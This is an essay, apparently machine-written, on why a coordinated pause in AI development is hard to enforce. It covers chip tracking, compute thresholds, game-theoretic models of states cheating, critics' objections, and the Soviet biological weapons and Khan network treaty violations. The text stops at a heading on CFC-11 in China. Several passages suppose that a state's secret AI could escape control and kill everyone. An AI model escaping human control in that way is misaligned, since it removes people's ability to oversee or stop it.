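# State interests, hidden computing and illicit chip trade as obstacles to a coordinated pause in AI development

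## What a pause would have to control, and when a state would cheat

A coordinated pause in AI development is an agreement among several states to halt or cap work on AI systems more capable than the existing ones. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), more than 30,000 people signed it. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually all economically relevant tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, uses "pause" to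 mean an international ban on creating such a system.

A company or country that pauses alone gives up its lead to competitors that carry on. PauseAI does not expect any country to do this, because the gains from speed stay at home while the dangers spread across the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after 12 months. It takes that long because about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and there is less and less to learn from a leader that has stopped. A mutual pause freezes the gap and can last longer, provided that both sides keep to it. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario and did not measure them. Still, the mechanism gives some support to the AI Futures Project's *How to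 pace the US frontier*, which makes a case for starting with domestic rules because slower American progress would slow China as well.

### Why the proposals control chips

Developers of a leading AI model need methods, skilled people, data and many specialised chips. Methods are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. People change employers, and a government that wants a secret project can order them to keep quiet. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and a serious project needs thousands of them. According to PauseAI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which cost about $10,000 each. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI.

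Few firms can make AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. That memory, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration would let inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and would let the parties stop production altogether if tracking failed.

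The Chinese chipmaker SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, but PauseAI reports that it can make AI chips on older equipment, about three years behind the leaders and with low yields. A pause that relied only on ASML and TSMC would not cover these chips, so inspectors would have to enter Chinese factories too.

Advocates often compare chips to the uranium and plutonium of nuclear arms control because, according to *If you can't trust, then verify*, tracking a single scarce resource deals with most of the danger. The comparison is somewhat generous, since a chip that could train a forbidden model can also run permitted services, so inspectors must learn what it is doing as well as where it is. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of chips into preventing misuse of monitored chips, steering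 new chips into monitored sites and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the required number shrinks. For this reason, some proposals add controls on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, for example, includes inspectors who would work inside AI companies and question staff.

### Units, thresholds and markets

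Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips vary in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes that power as 989 trillion FLOP per second. At this rate, one H100 running continuously would need about 320 years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10,000 of them would need 12 days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their full rated speed.

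A threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement registers, monitors or forbids an activity. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Declared compute is the chips that a state has reported to the other parties or to inspectors, and the rest of its chips are undeclared compute. Verification is how the parties check that others keep the agreement. Defection means breaking it, openly or in secret, while others keep it.

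Undeclared chips can come from a state's own factories or from trade. Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Diversion happens when someone buys such goods legally and sends them on to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Grey-market sales are legal where they take place but break the exporting state's rules or the maker's terms, while black-market sales are illegal where they take place. A dealer who sells restricted American chips in a country with no such restrictions is trading on the grey market, but the same sale would be on the black market if that country joined a pause and banned it.

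### When cheating pays

Take a state that follows realpolitik, which is to say that it acts on national power and advantage rather than on principle or promises. It has joined a pause and is considering a secret project. Let p be the probability that the others catch it, L the penalty it then suffers, and G the gain if it gets away with the project. The expected loss from cheating is pL and the expected gain is (1 − p)G, so the state cheats if

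pL < (1 − p)G, that is, if p < G/(G + L).

If the gain is nine times the penalty, G/(G + L) is 9/10, so the chance of detection must exceed 90% to deter cheating. This threshold falls to 50% when the gain and penalty are equal, and to 10% when the penalty is nine times the gain.

No court can fine a great power, so much of L is the loss of the pause itself, because the other side resumes racing when it discovers the cheating. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 from cheating unnoticed and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating therefore gains it 0.7 if unnoticed and loses it 1.5 if caught, so a detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides them. Even monitoring that removes the incentive would not make the pause safe, because a state that cheated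 anyway would still go undetected about 68% of the time.

Detecting a secret project helps only if the other parties still have time to respond. In Gan's model, a secret project that the follower starts at the beginning of a pause would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Because the world's stock of chips keeps growing, the same project started two years into the pause would take less than six months. To keep a 32% chance of discovering it in half the time, the parties need about twice as much monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them from about month 19, or from about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. If the pause also capped chip production, the time to respond would presumably shrink more slowly.

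Only the ratio of G to L matters in the formula, so the parties can either lower the gain or raise the penalty. Tripling the penalty in the nine-to-one case lowers the required detection rate from 90% to 75%, and so does cutting the gain to a third. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) proposes that the United States threaten throttling to push China towards a mutual deal. If that threat stayed in force after the deal was signed, it would raise L. On the gain side, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that an agreement is more stable when verification makes it hard for a defector to build a large lead.

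Third, the required detection rate falls if the state believes its own secret project might escape control and harm it along with everyone else, because the expected gain from going undetected is then smaller than G. Mild worry lowers the rate only slightly, but strong worry can lower it to zero. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 10% and G is still nine times the penalty. If the disaster would be as bad as success would be good, the required rate falls from 90% to 88%. If it would be five times as bad, the rate falls to 78%. If it would be nine times as bad, the expected gain is zero, and the state gains nothing by cheating even if there are no inspectors.

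### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists call the situations on either side of that line the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at the RAND Corporation in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will join in, and the rabbit if not.

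Gan treats the pause as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, treat it as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Both sets of payoffs are invented to show the structure:

| What a state gets if | Gan | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 2.5 | 10 |
| it races and the rival holds back | 3.2 | 2 |
| both race | 1.0 | 1 |
| it holds back and the rival races | 0.6 | 0 |

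With Gan's numbers, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so only the fear of discovery keeps a state in the pause. With Katzke and Futerman's, a state that expects its rival to hold back has no wish to cheat, but it may doubt that the rival will. If it puts the chance of the rival's restraint at t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), so it should hold back whenever t is above one ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. Inspectors would then be there mainly to reassure. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise describe verification as a source of greater confidence that others are keeping shared commitments.

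Much of the dispute over a pause is about which of these games fits. That depends on how the prize compares with the shared danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) calculates the dividing line for two equal countries. If haste raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and first place is worth 10 more than second, haste brings an expected gain of 2. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm that haste does to both countries is below 2, and a stag hunt if it is above. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar line based on the probability of disaster. The race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 50% risk if the two are equal in size.

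Roussel and colleagues also vary the size of the lead and the value of second place. They consider evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all race with a 15% risk of disaster and little doubt about the technology. In their model, racing is the only stable outcome if states regard losing control as less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced. If the loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit, the 1.6 threshold falls to about 0.8. When one country is well ahead, the laggard has more reason to race.

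These calculations depend on how much danger governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues think that this perception is rising, and cite expert statements, polls and the founding of government safety institutes, though they concede that there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium. Public alarm and new institutes are weak evidence of what a government would do with a decisive advantage within reach. The stag hunt can also fail if only one government is sceptical. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control sees little danger in its own project, and so faces a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival does not. Without a high enough chance of detection, it will race. A rival that foresees this does best to race too, unless it fears disaster enough to stop alone.

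## The argument that pause advocates misjudge states and markets

Critics of a pause expect most governments to see a large prize, trust their own engineers and race for it. They also expect a government that cheats to find someone willing to sell it the chips. Critics developed the argument in 2023, in reply to the open letter calling for a six-month pause.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories, not states, for a pause. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. It also called for regulators to track large pools of computing power, but did not explain how anyone would check that a laboratory had stopped, or what would happen to one that had not.

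In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute responded to the concern that other countries would catch up during a pause. It said that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by building a system that may be impossible to control. The first argument holds only for a short pause, and the institute admitted in the same document that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months.

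The laboratories carried on, and six months later Max Tegmark, the co-founder of the institute who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not halted their work because they were in a "race to the bottom". Tegmark had not expected the letter to stop them. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The episode is good evidence that companies will not stop on request, but much weaker evidence about a treaty, because the letter did not ask any state to sign anything or protect laboratories that stopped from those that continued.

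### Why politics might produce the wrong pause

In September 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose raised two objections to a pause. She argued that states would refuse a global pause, or sign it and continue covertly, because each stands to gain so much wealth and military power. She also argued that a pause that did hold would be dangerous, because the world government enforcing it would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny" (quoted in Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*).

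Belrose therefore considered a pause in only a few Western countries the realistic case, and expected it to backfire. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers to move to countries without rules, and hardware to keep improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. The sudden jump in capability that Belrose feared assumes a pause on software alone, which is what most proposals at the time involved. An agreement that also limited chip production would make the jump smaller.

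In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht reaches a similar forecast by looking at American politics. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, wrote it in spring 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht accepts the advocates' view of the danger for the sake of argument and asks who would vote for a pause. Leicht expects a coalition of people worried about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth and human extinction. Those worried about extinction have the smallest constituency, so they lose whenever the others want something different. Politicians facing an election would pass the domestic moratorium, claim victory and leave the treaty for later. Computing power, money and talent would then concentrate outside the United States, possibly outside any democracy.

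In a published answer, pause advocates say they expect American security officials to oppose a unilateral pause strongly, and the president either to veto it or to use the pressure to negotiate an international one. They also think that a movement strong enough to pass such a costly bill could also shape it. They add that the bill already bans the export of advanced American AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws. Leicht had acknowledged the export controls, but thinks they do nothing about chips already abroad or about supply chains that move over time.

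Leicht replied that the advocates' forecast requires a security establishment powerful enough to delay a popular moratorium for months or years of negotiation, yet unable or unwilling to kill it. This is a fair criticism, but Leicht's own forecast needs a similarly delicate balance. The coalition must overcome the AI industry and the security establishment, and then fail to keep its own safeguards. Both forecasts rest only on judgements about American politics. If the bill or a successor attracts moderate votes, the survival or removal of the export clause will be a useful sign of which is right.

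### What a leading developer concedes

Some of the strongest evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Its *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The company expects that it would join a slowdown or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But it concedes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". It also notes that verification for earlier arms agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, took decades to build, and that AI developers do not have that long.

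The comparison with silos applies to a training run, which may look like ordinary commercial computing from outside. It does not show that a state can easily hide the building, the power supply and the chips. Anthropic itself separates detecting a violation from the more demanding task of verifying that everyone has stopped, and says even detection is much harder than for other technologies.

Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts five barriers to such an agreement:

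1. There is too little time to build verification and trust.
2. Earlier arms control is a poor model, because AI training is easier to hide and the reward for cheating is larger.
3. Verification has to cover every serious developer in the world.
4. The parties would have to control the chip supply chain, with physical monitoring.
5. China is unlikely to take part.

Goldstein credits Anthropic with the first four and faults the company for never mentioning China. The credit is a little generous for chips, because the sentence Goldstein quotes from Anthropic, about computing power setting the pace of progress, describes a future in which AI does the research and is not about enforcing a pause. Goldstein writes that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage, but gives no evidence for this reading of its motives. Goldstein does not oppose attempting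 a pause, and ends the article by preferring a collective effort against steep odds to passivity.

Chinese readers can be just as suspicious of American motives. In Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers note that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it released the report, and launched two new models five days after it. They also cite press reports that the company had engineers at the National Security Agency helping to design offensive cyber operations. This suggests how a Chinese official might receive an American company's argument for a pause, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

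Critics make five claims: governments will not give up an advantage; a state that defects in secret gains the most; illicit trade will supply that state with chips; states outside the agreement will carry on developing AI; and enforcement would need so much coercion that it could bring war or tyranny. Different evidence bears on each claim, and a pause could survive some of these problems but fail because of another.

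### Governments will not give up an advantage

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, international relations researcher Muhammad Amir applies this argument to the most modest kind of pause, a verified slowdown limited to the few frontier developers and triggered by agreed signs of danger. He argues that even this would require states to restrain something they associate with survival. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm in Beijing, or that Beijing would stop while American firms led. The Fudan researchers go further and write that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily.

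Recent US government actions support their argument. They report that on 1 May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to put advanced AI on its classified networks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company withdrew both from all customers. The order is evidence that a government can halt the use of a leading model within days once it sees a security threat. But its purpose was to keep a capability from foreigners, which is very different from giving it up.

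The claim is too strong as a general law about states. Heninger lists technologies that governments or societies have held back for decades, including human genetic modification, geoengineering and ever larger nuclear bombs, the biggest of which exploded in 1961. But few of these offered a government anything like the wealth and power that AI seems to promise. Heninger replies that policymakers do not know they will get those gains, only that somebody is telling them so, as the promoters of other technologies did.

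However, the danger is also uncertain, since leading scientists still disagree about whether superintelligence is close or dangerous. *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) points out that nuclear treaties came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while a pause would have to come before anyone had built the superintelligence it was meant to prevent. Nobody sold nuclear weapons for profit, whereas states that limited AI would also give up progress in medicine, software and materials.

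Pause advocates reply that a state which understood the danger would not see a pause as giving up an advantage. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt, argues this in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. On this view, nuclear weapons strengthen the state that owns them, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builders and everyone else. Governments that believed this would be in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. The advocates' case would be stronger if a leading state accepted foreign inspectors in its most valuable data centres, or gave up a planned model that its engineers thought they could control. Their case would be much weaker if a government publicly accepted the danger and still expanded its programme.

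### A secret defector gains most

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 forum post, gives a mathematical version of this claim. In a game that goes on indefinitely, players can sustain cooperation because a player who cheats loses the benefits of all the later rounds. A race to superintelligence may have a last round, because once one side is so far ahead that the others give up, nobody is left to punish it.

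The post then applies a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a state gets and what it could have got by choosing differently, and the state picks the option whose largest possible regret is smaller. Let V be the value of sole control over superintelligence, and L again the penalty for being caught. A state that pauses while its rival secretly wins has a regret of at least V, while one that cheats and fails has a regret of L. If V is far larger than L, a state following the rule cheats.

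The author uses this rule because nobody can know how likely a rival is to defect. But the rule counts only the worst cases, so the chance of detection, which is decisive in the condition p < G/(G + L), has no effect. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the cheat's own AI escapes control, as a reader of the post objected. If the cheat's loss from that disaster is D, its worst regret from cheating is the larger of L and D, and the same rule recommends the pause when D exceeds V. The author answered that inspectors could not tell whether a rival was using its chips for safety research or for a secret bid, and that a new method might reach a dangerous capability with less computing than the limit allowed.

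How quickly other firms would notice that one had kept going matters more than the formula suggests. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) describes a model of competing firms in which low trust always leads to a race to disaster. With somewhat more trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. If detection is fast enough, stopping becomes self-enforcing because no firm has time to profit from continuing.

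Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated what would happen if the United States and China both signed a pause and both cheated undetected. One thought that even this would slow AI down a good deal, because secret programmes would lose the commercial profits that drive the race and could not improve their systems by releasing them to the public and seeing what went wrong. Others replied that safety research would be limited to the last public models while the secret ones advanced, so the gap between capability and control might widen.

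*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* argues that a pause is meaningless if defection can't be detected. The first reader's argument is a good answer to this, because a pause with some undetected defection could still gain time. Whether that time would be worth having depends on how fast a secret programme could advance without customers, and how fast safety research could advance without access to that programme. Nobody has measured either speed. Evidence that classified projects keep pace with commercial ones would favour the critics.

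### Illicit trade will supply the defector

The critics give little detail about markets. Belrose predicted illegal laboratories using foreign hardware, and Leicht expects supply chains to migrate, but neither estimates how many chips a defector could get. Amir offers a concrete example. Within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone, and Amir concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". But this is evidence of substitution by a domestic industry, not of smuggling. It is also compatible with a large delay, since PauseAI estimates that SMIC's AI chips are about three years behind.

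Some buyers will almost certainly get banned chips, but whether they get enough for a forbidden project depends on where the agreement sets its threshold. At full rated speed, a six-month training run needs about 64 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 64,000 to reach 10²⁷, and real runs need more. A smuggling ring that moved a few hundred chips would defeat a ban at the bottom of the range that current proposals cover, but would hardly matter at the top.

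Better training methods reduce the number of smuggled chips a secret project would need. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which then cost around $1 million. Pause advocates have addressed this problem. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether every policy has a breakdown point, a size of training run below which no government can enforce the rules. Heninger is more hopeful, and expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically in a long pause as money and talent leave the field. That is plausible for companies, which need revenue, but a state that wanted a secret project could fund the research itself.

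Seizures alone cannot settle the claim, because they are evidence both that smugglers are operating and that authorities are catching some of them. Better evidence would include estimates of the total volume of the trade, the premium buyers pay over the legal price, and whether the chips end up in clusters large enough for a banned training run. The critics would also need evidence that the trade could survive a pause, which would make much of today's grey market illegal.

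### States outside the agreement will carry on

Leicht argues that a single country that stays out is enough to ruin a pause, because it becomes the obvious "compute haven" for everyone who wants to continue. Barnett made the same point with tax havens, which survive because each one profits from the money that flows in, even though most governments would like to close them. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* appeals to nuclear history, stating in its subtitle that a non-proliferation treaty did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

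Nuclear weapons still spread to some countries. Heninger counts about ten nuclear-armed countries, far fewer than could have built the bomb, and regards the record as mixed. In the same essay, he responds more generally to the idea that development would move to havens abroad. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. These clusters are hard to build, and when regulation crushes one, it does not usually reappear in another country. Copying an existing technology is much easier. Pausing before a dangerous system exists is therefore easier than stopping the spread of one that does.

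This reply works better against small havens than against China. Unless it had already built up a stock, a country with no advanced chip industry would have to import thousands of processors through a supply chain that members of the agreement could control, so Leicht's single holdout is less of a threat than it sounds. China has its own laboratories, engineers and chip factories, and Goldstein is right that a global pause can't be achieved without its participation.

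China might have a reason to join a pause, since *Pause from behind* argues that a state that is behind might even gain by stopping first. The paper assumes that whoever finishes the race either controls the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone, and that the second outcome becomes less likely the longer the leader pauses. Under some conditions, the state that is behind does best to stop and prove that it has stopped, so that the leader can slow down. This requires a government that would rather live under its rival's power than run a larger risk of extinction, which is hard to expect of a great power.

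A country that is behind in AI could also support a pause out of self-interest, since it could build chip factories while the leader is held back. One Astral Codex Ten reader expected China to accept a mutual pause for this reason, and thought the United States should refuse one unless it also covered chips, chip factories and the technology for making them. Another replied that China has a stronger incentive to agree while it is behind, which is a reason to start talks early. Goldstein's doubt about China would be stronger if Beijing rejected monitoring of chip production even when the same rules applied to American firms, and much weaker if Beijing accepted those rules.

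### Enforcement will bring war or tyranny

The fear of war has some basis in what advocates have written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent, argued in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Belrose expected a country with strong domestic support for the pause to be tempted to attack others before their research went too far. The threat of such strikes is dangerous even if none takes place. If the suspected data centre belongs to a nuclear power, a mistaken report could start a conflict.

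Barnett's argument about tyranny rests on the falling price of computing, which has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945. A ban that made hardware ten times as expensive might lose its effect within about a decade. After that, stopping dangerous training would require every government to watch ordinary computers and suppress the publication of new methods. Barnett thought a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a global police state.

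Heninger answers this argument with the example of American nuclear power. No new plants were built for 45 years after 1978, because regulators kept adding requirements until construction was no longer profitable. This happened without the war, collapse or dictatorship that someone in 1978 might have predicted, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The case shows that a democracy can stifle a major industry with ordinary law. It is much less informative about a treaty, because no rival power stood to gain a decisive military lead by building the reactors that Americans did not.

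Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Heninger's historical cases cover pauses of about 50 years, and the essay reports Barnett's view that ordinary regulation might hold back AI for that long, while a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. For a pause of ten or twenty years, the tyranny objection depends mainly on how small a dangerous project can become. As long as such a project needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can limit their checks to factories and large data centres. If a few hundred ordinary processors were enough, Barnett's prediction would be much more plausible, and the pause would have to end or become far more intrusive.

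### Have advocates ignored these problems?

Pause advocates largely did misjudge states and markets in March 2023, but three years later the charge no longer fits the main proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) based their draft treaty on the assumption that the parties do not trust each other. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea of a mutual pause in a post that listed Chinese refusal and secret Chinese defection among the reasons to worry about a pause. AI Frontiers discusses the sceptics' objection that countries will reject monitoring that might leak their trade secrets.

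Pause advocates' optimism is now mostly about politics. Leicht accepts that safety researchers have produced technically sound ideas for a treaty, but complains that hardly anyone has a strategy for getting states to sign it. AI Frontiers' title presents a slowdown as ready whenever politicians are, as if only their willingness were missing. But governments' willingness also affects how a treaty is designed. An Astral Codex Ten reader put the odds that the American military would voluntarily admit Chinese inspectors at close to zero, and suspected that two governments that both meant to cheat would deliberately negotiate weak monitoring. The resulting treaty could have full political support and still fail to detect any cheating. The advocates' plans have no good protection against this, beyond the hope that leaders will be frightened enough to want inspections that work.

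The critics' alternatives face a related problem. Leicht proposes transparency rules first, then independent audits, and later narrow laws to fix the problems auditors find. Advocates ask what happens if the auditors find that a system is too dangerous to build. A country that then stopped alone would face the same rivals, secret projects and havens that Leicht describes. Amir avoids this problem by choosing restraints that help each state whatever its rivals do, such as human authorisation of lethal force and crisis hotlines between governments. These could make a race less likely to end in accidental war, but they would not slow it.

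## Three earlier treaties that were secretly broken

Critics expect states and traders to cheat secretly on a pause, as some have on earlier treaties. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to develop them. A network led by a Pakistani metallurgist sold uranium-enrichment technology to three governments that had promised not to seek nuclear weapons. Firms in eastern China went back to an ozone-destroying gas after a worldwide ban on its production.

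### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lack of inspections was common at the time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification, but only two major non-nuclear ones since the Second World War, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe.

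The United States gave up little by signing, because President Nixon had ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The Soviet Union expanded its own work. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, an officially civilian agency that came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people at research institutes, pilot plants and factories. Five of the production plants could serve civilian or military purposes. Soviet anthrax research had real civilian uses, which made the cover more believable. One of the institutes involved had developed a vaccine that cut cases in cattle and people tenfold, according to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*.

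Soviet officials wanted the weapons, and some also distrusted the other side. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later said he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured sites in the United States in December 1991. The treaty had no inspections, so it could not correct that belief or make cheating risky. This makes it hard to tell whether Moscow was in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust.

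In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after someone removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The American government publicly voiced its suspicions the following year, but outside experts could not examine the site or the patients, and some found the meat story plausible.

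The physical evidence survived because local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1994 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of them had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind of the plant. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* reports the bacterium's genome, recovered from the samples decades later. For 13 years, good evidence of a violation had existed in a city where no foreign investigator could look for it.

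Western governments learned the size of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in 1989. He said it was ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, because they did not want to endanger his reforms. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and banned further offensive work. He also acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which had happened while he was the Communist Party's chief in the region. Alibek emigrated to the United States the same year and confirmed Pasechnik's account. Russia agreed to visits by American and British experts, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the defence ministry's own laboratories.

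The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for cheating, even after Britain and the United States found out. When the penalty L is this close to zero, the condition p < G/(G + L) holds even for a state that is almost certain to be caught, so it still gains by cheating. Inspections alone would not have changed this, because the other parties also had to be willing to act on what inspectors found, and in 1989 they had bigger concerns.

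### The Khan network

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and allow inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check the nuclear material they declare. Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 and concluded an inspection agreement in 1980. Iran and North Korea had also joined. All three bought technology for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. A weapons programme needs thousands of these machines.

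The seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a supplier to the European enrichment company Urenco. Khan returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs, knowing which firms made the parts, and used both the designs and his knowledge to develop a bomb for Pakistan, which had never joined the treaty. His network sold to Iran from about 1987 and added North Korea and Libya during the 1990s. All three buyers wanted a route to nuclear weapons. The middlemen did it for money. How much the Pakistani state knew is still disputed. In 2004 there was no evidence that President Pervez Musharraf's government had known of the transfers to Libya, but Khan later said that the army had known about shipments to North Korea.

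B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, took orders and found manufacturers. Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya, though the company denied wrongdoing. Other parts came from dealers and workshops in Europe, Turkey and South Africa. The network avoided export controls largely by placing orders in countries that had none. Malaysia did not pass a general law on such exports until 2010, so some of this was grey-market trade, which broke only the rules that the main nuclear suppliers had agreed among themselves.

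American and British intelligence agencies had watched the network for several years before they moved against it. In October 2003 they learned that the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The owner agreed to divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts. In December Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The seizure contributed to this decision by making further denial very difficult, but Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March.

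Libya then handed over equipment and documents and told inspectors where it had bought them. The IAEA learned from this that Iran, another customer, had obtained drawings of an advanced centrifuge and left them out of its declaration. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan did not allow foreign investigators to question him. According to the White House, the last of Libya's nuclear weapons equipment was in the United States by 7 March. In April the Security Council required every state to control exports of goods related to weapons of mass destruction.

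Libya had gained little from years of buying. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said its nuclear programme was in the very initial stages. Breaking up the network ended its sales, but other governments that already had the designs and skills could carry on without it. Iran went on enriching uranium. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in January 2003, tested a plutonium bomb in 2006 and in 2010 showed a visiting American scientist a modern centrifuge plant that no inspector had seen.

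### CFC-11 in eastern China

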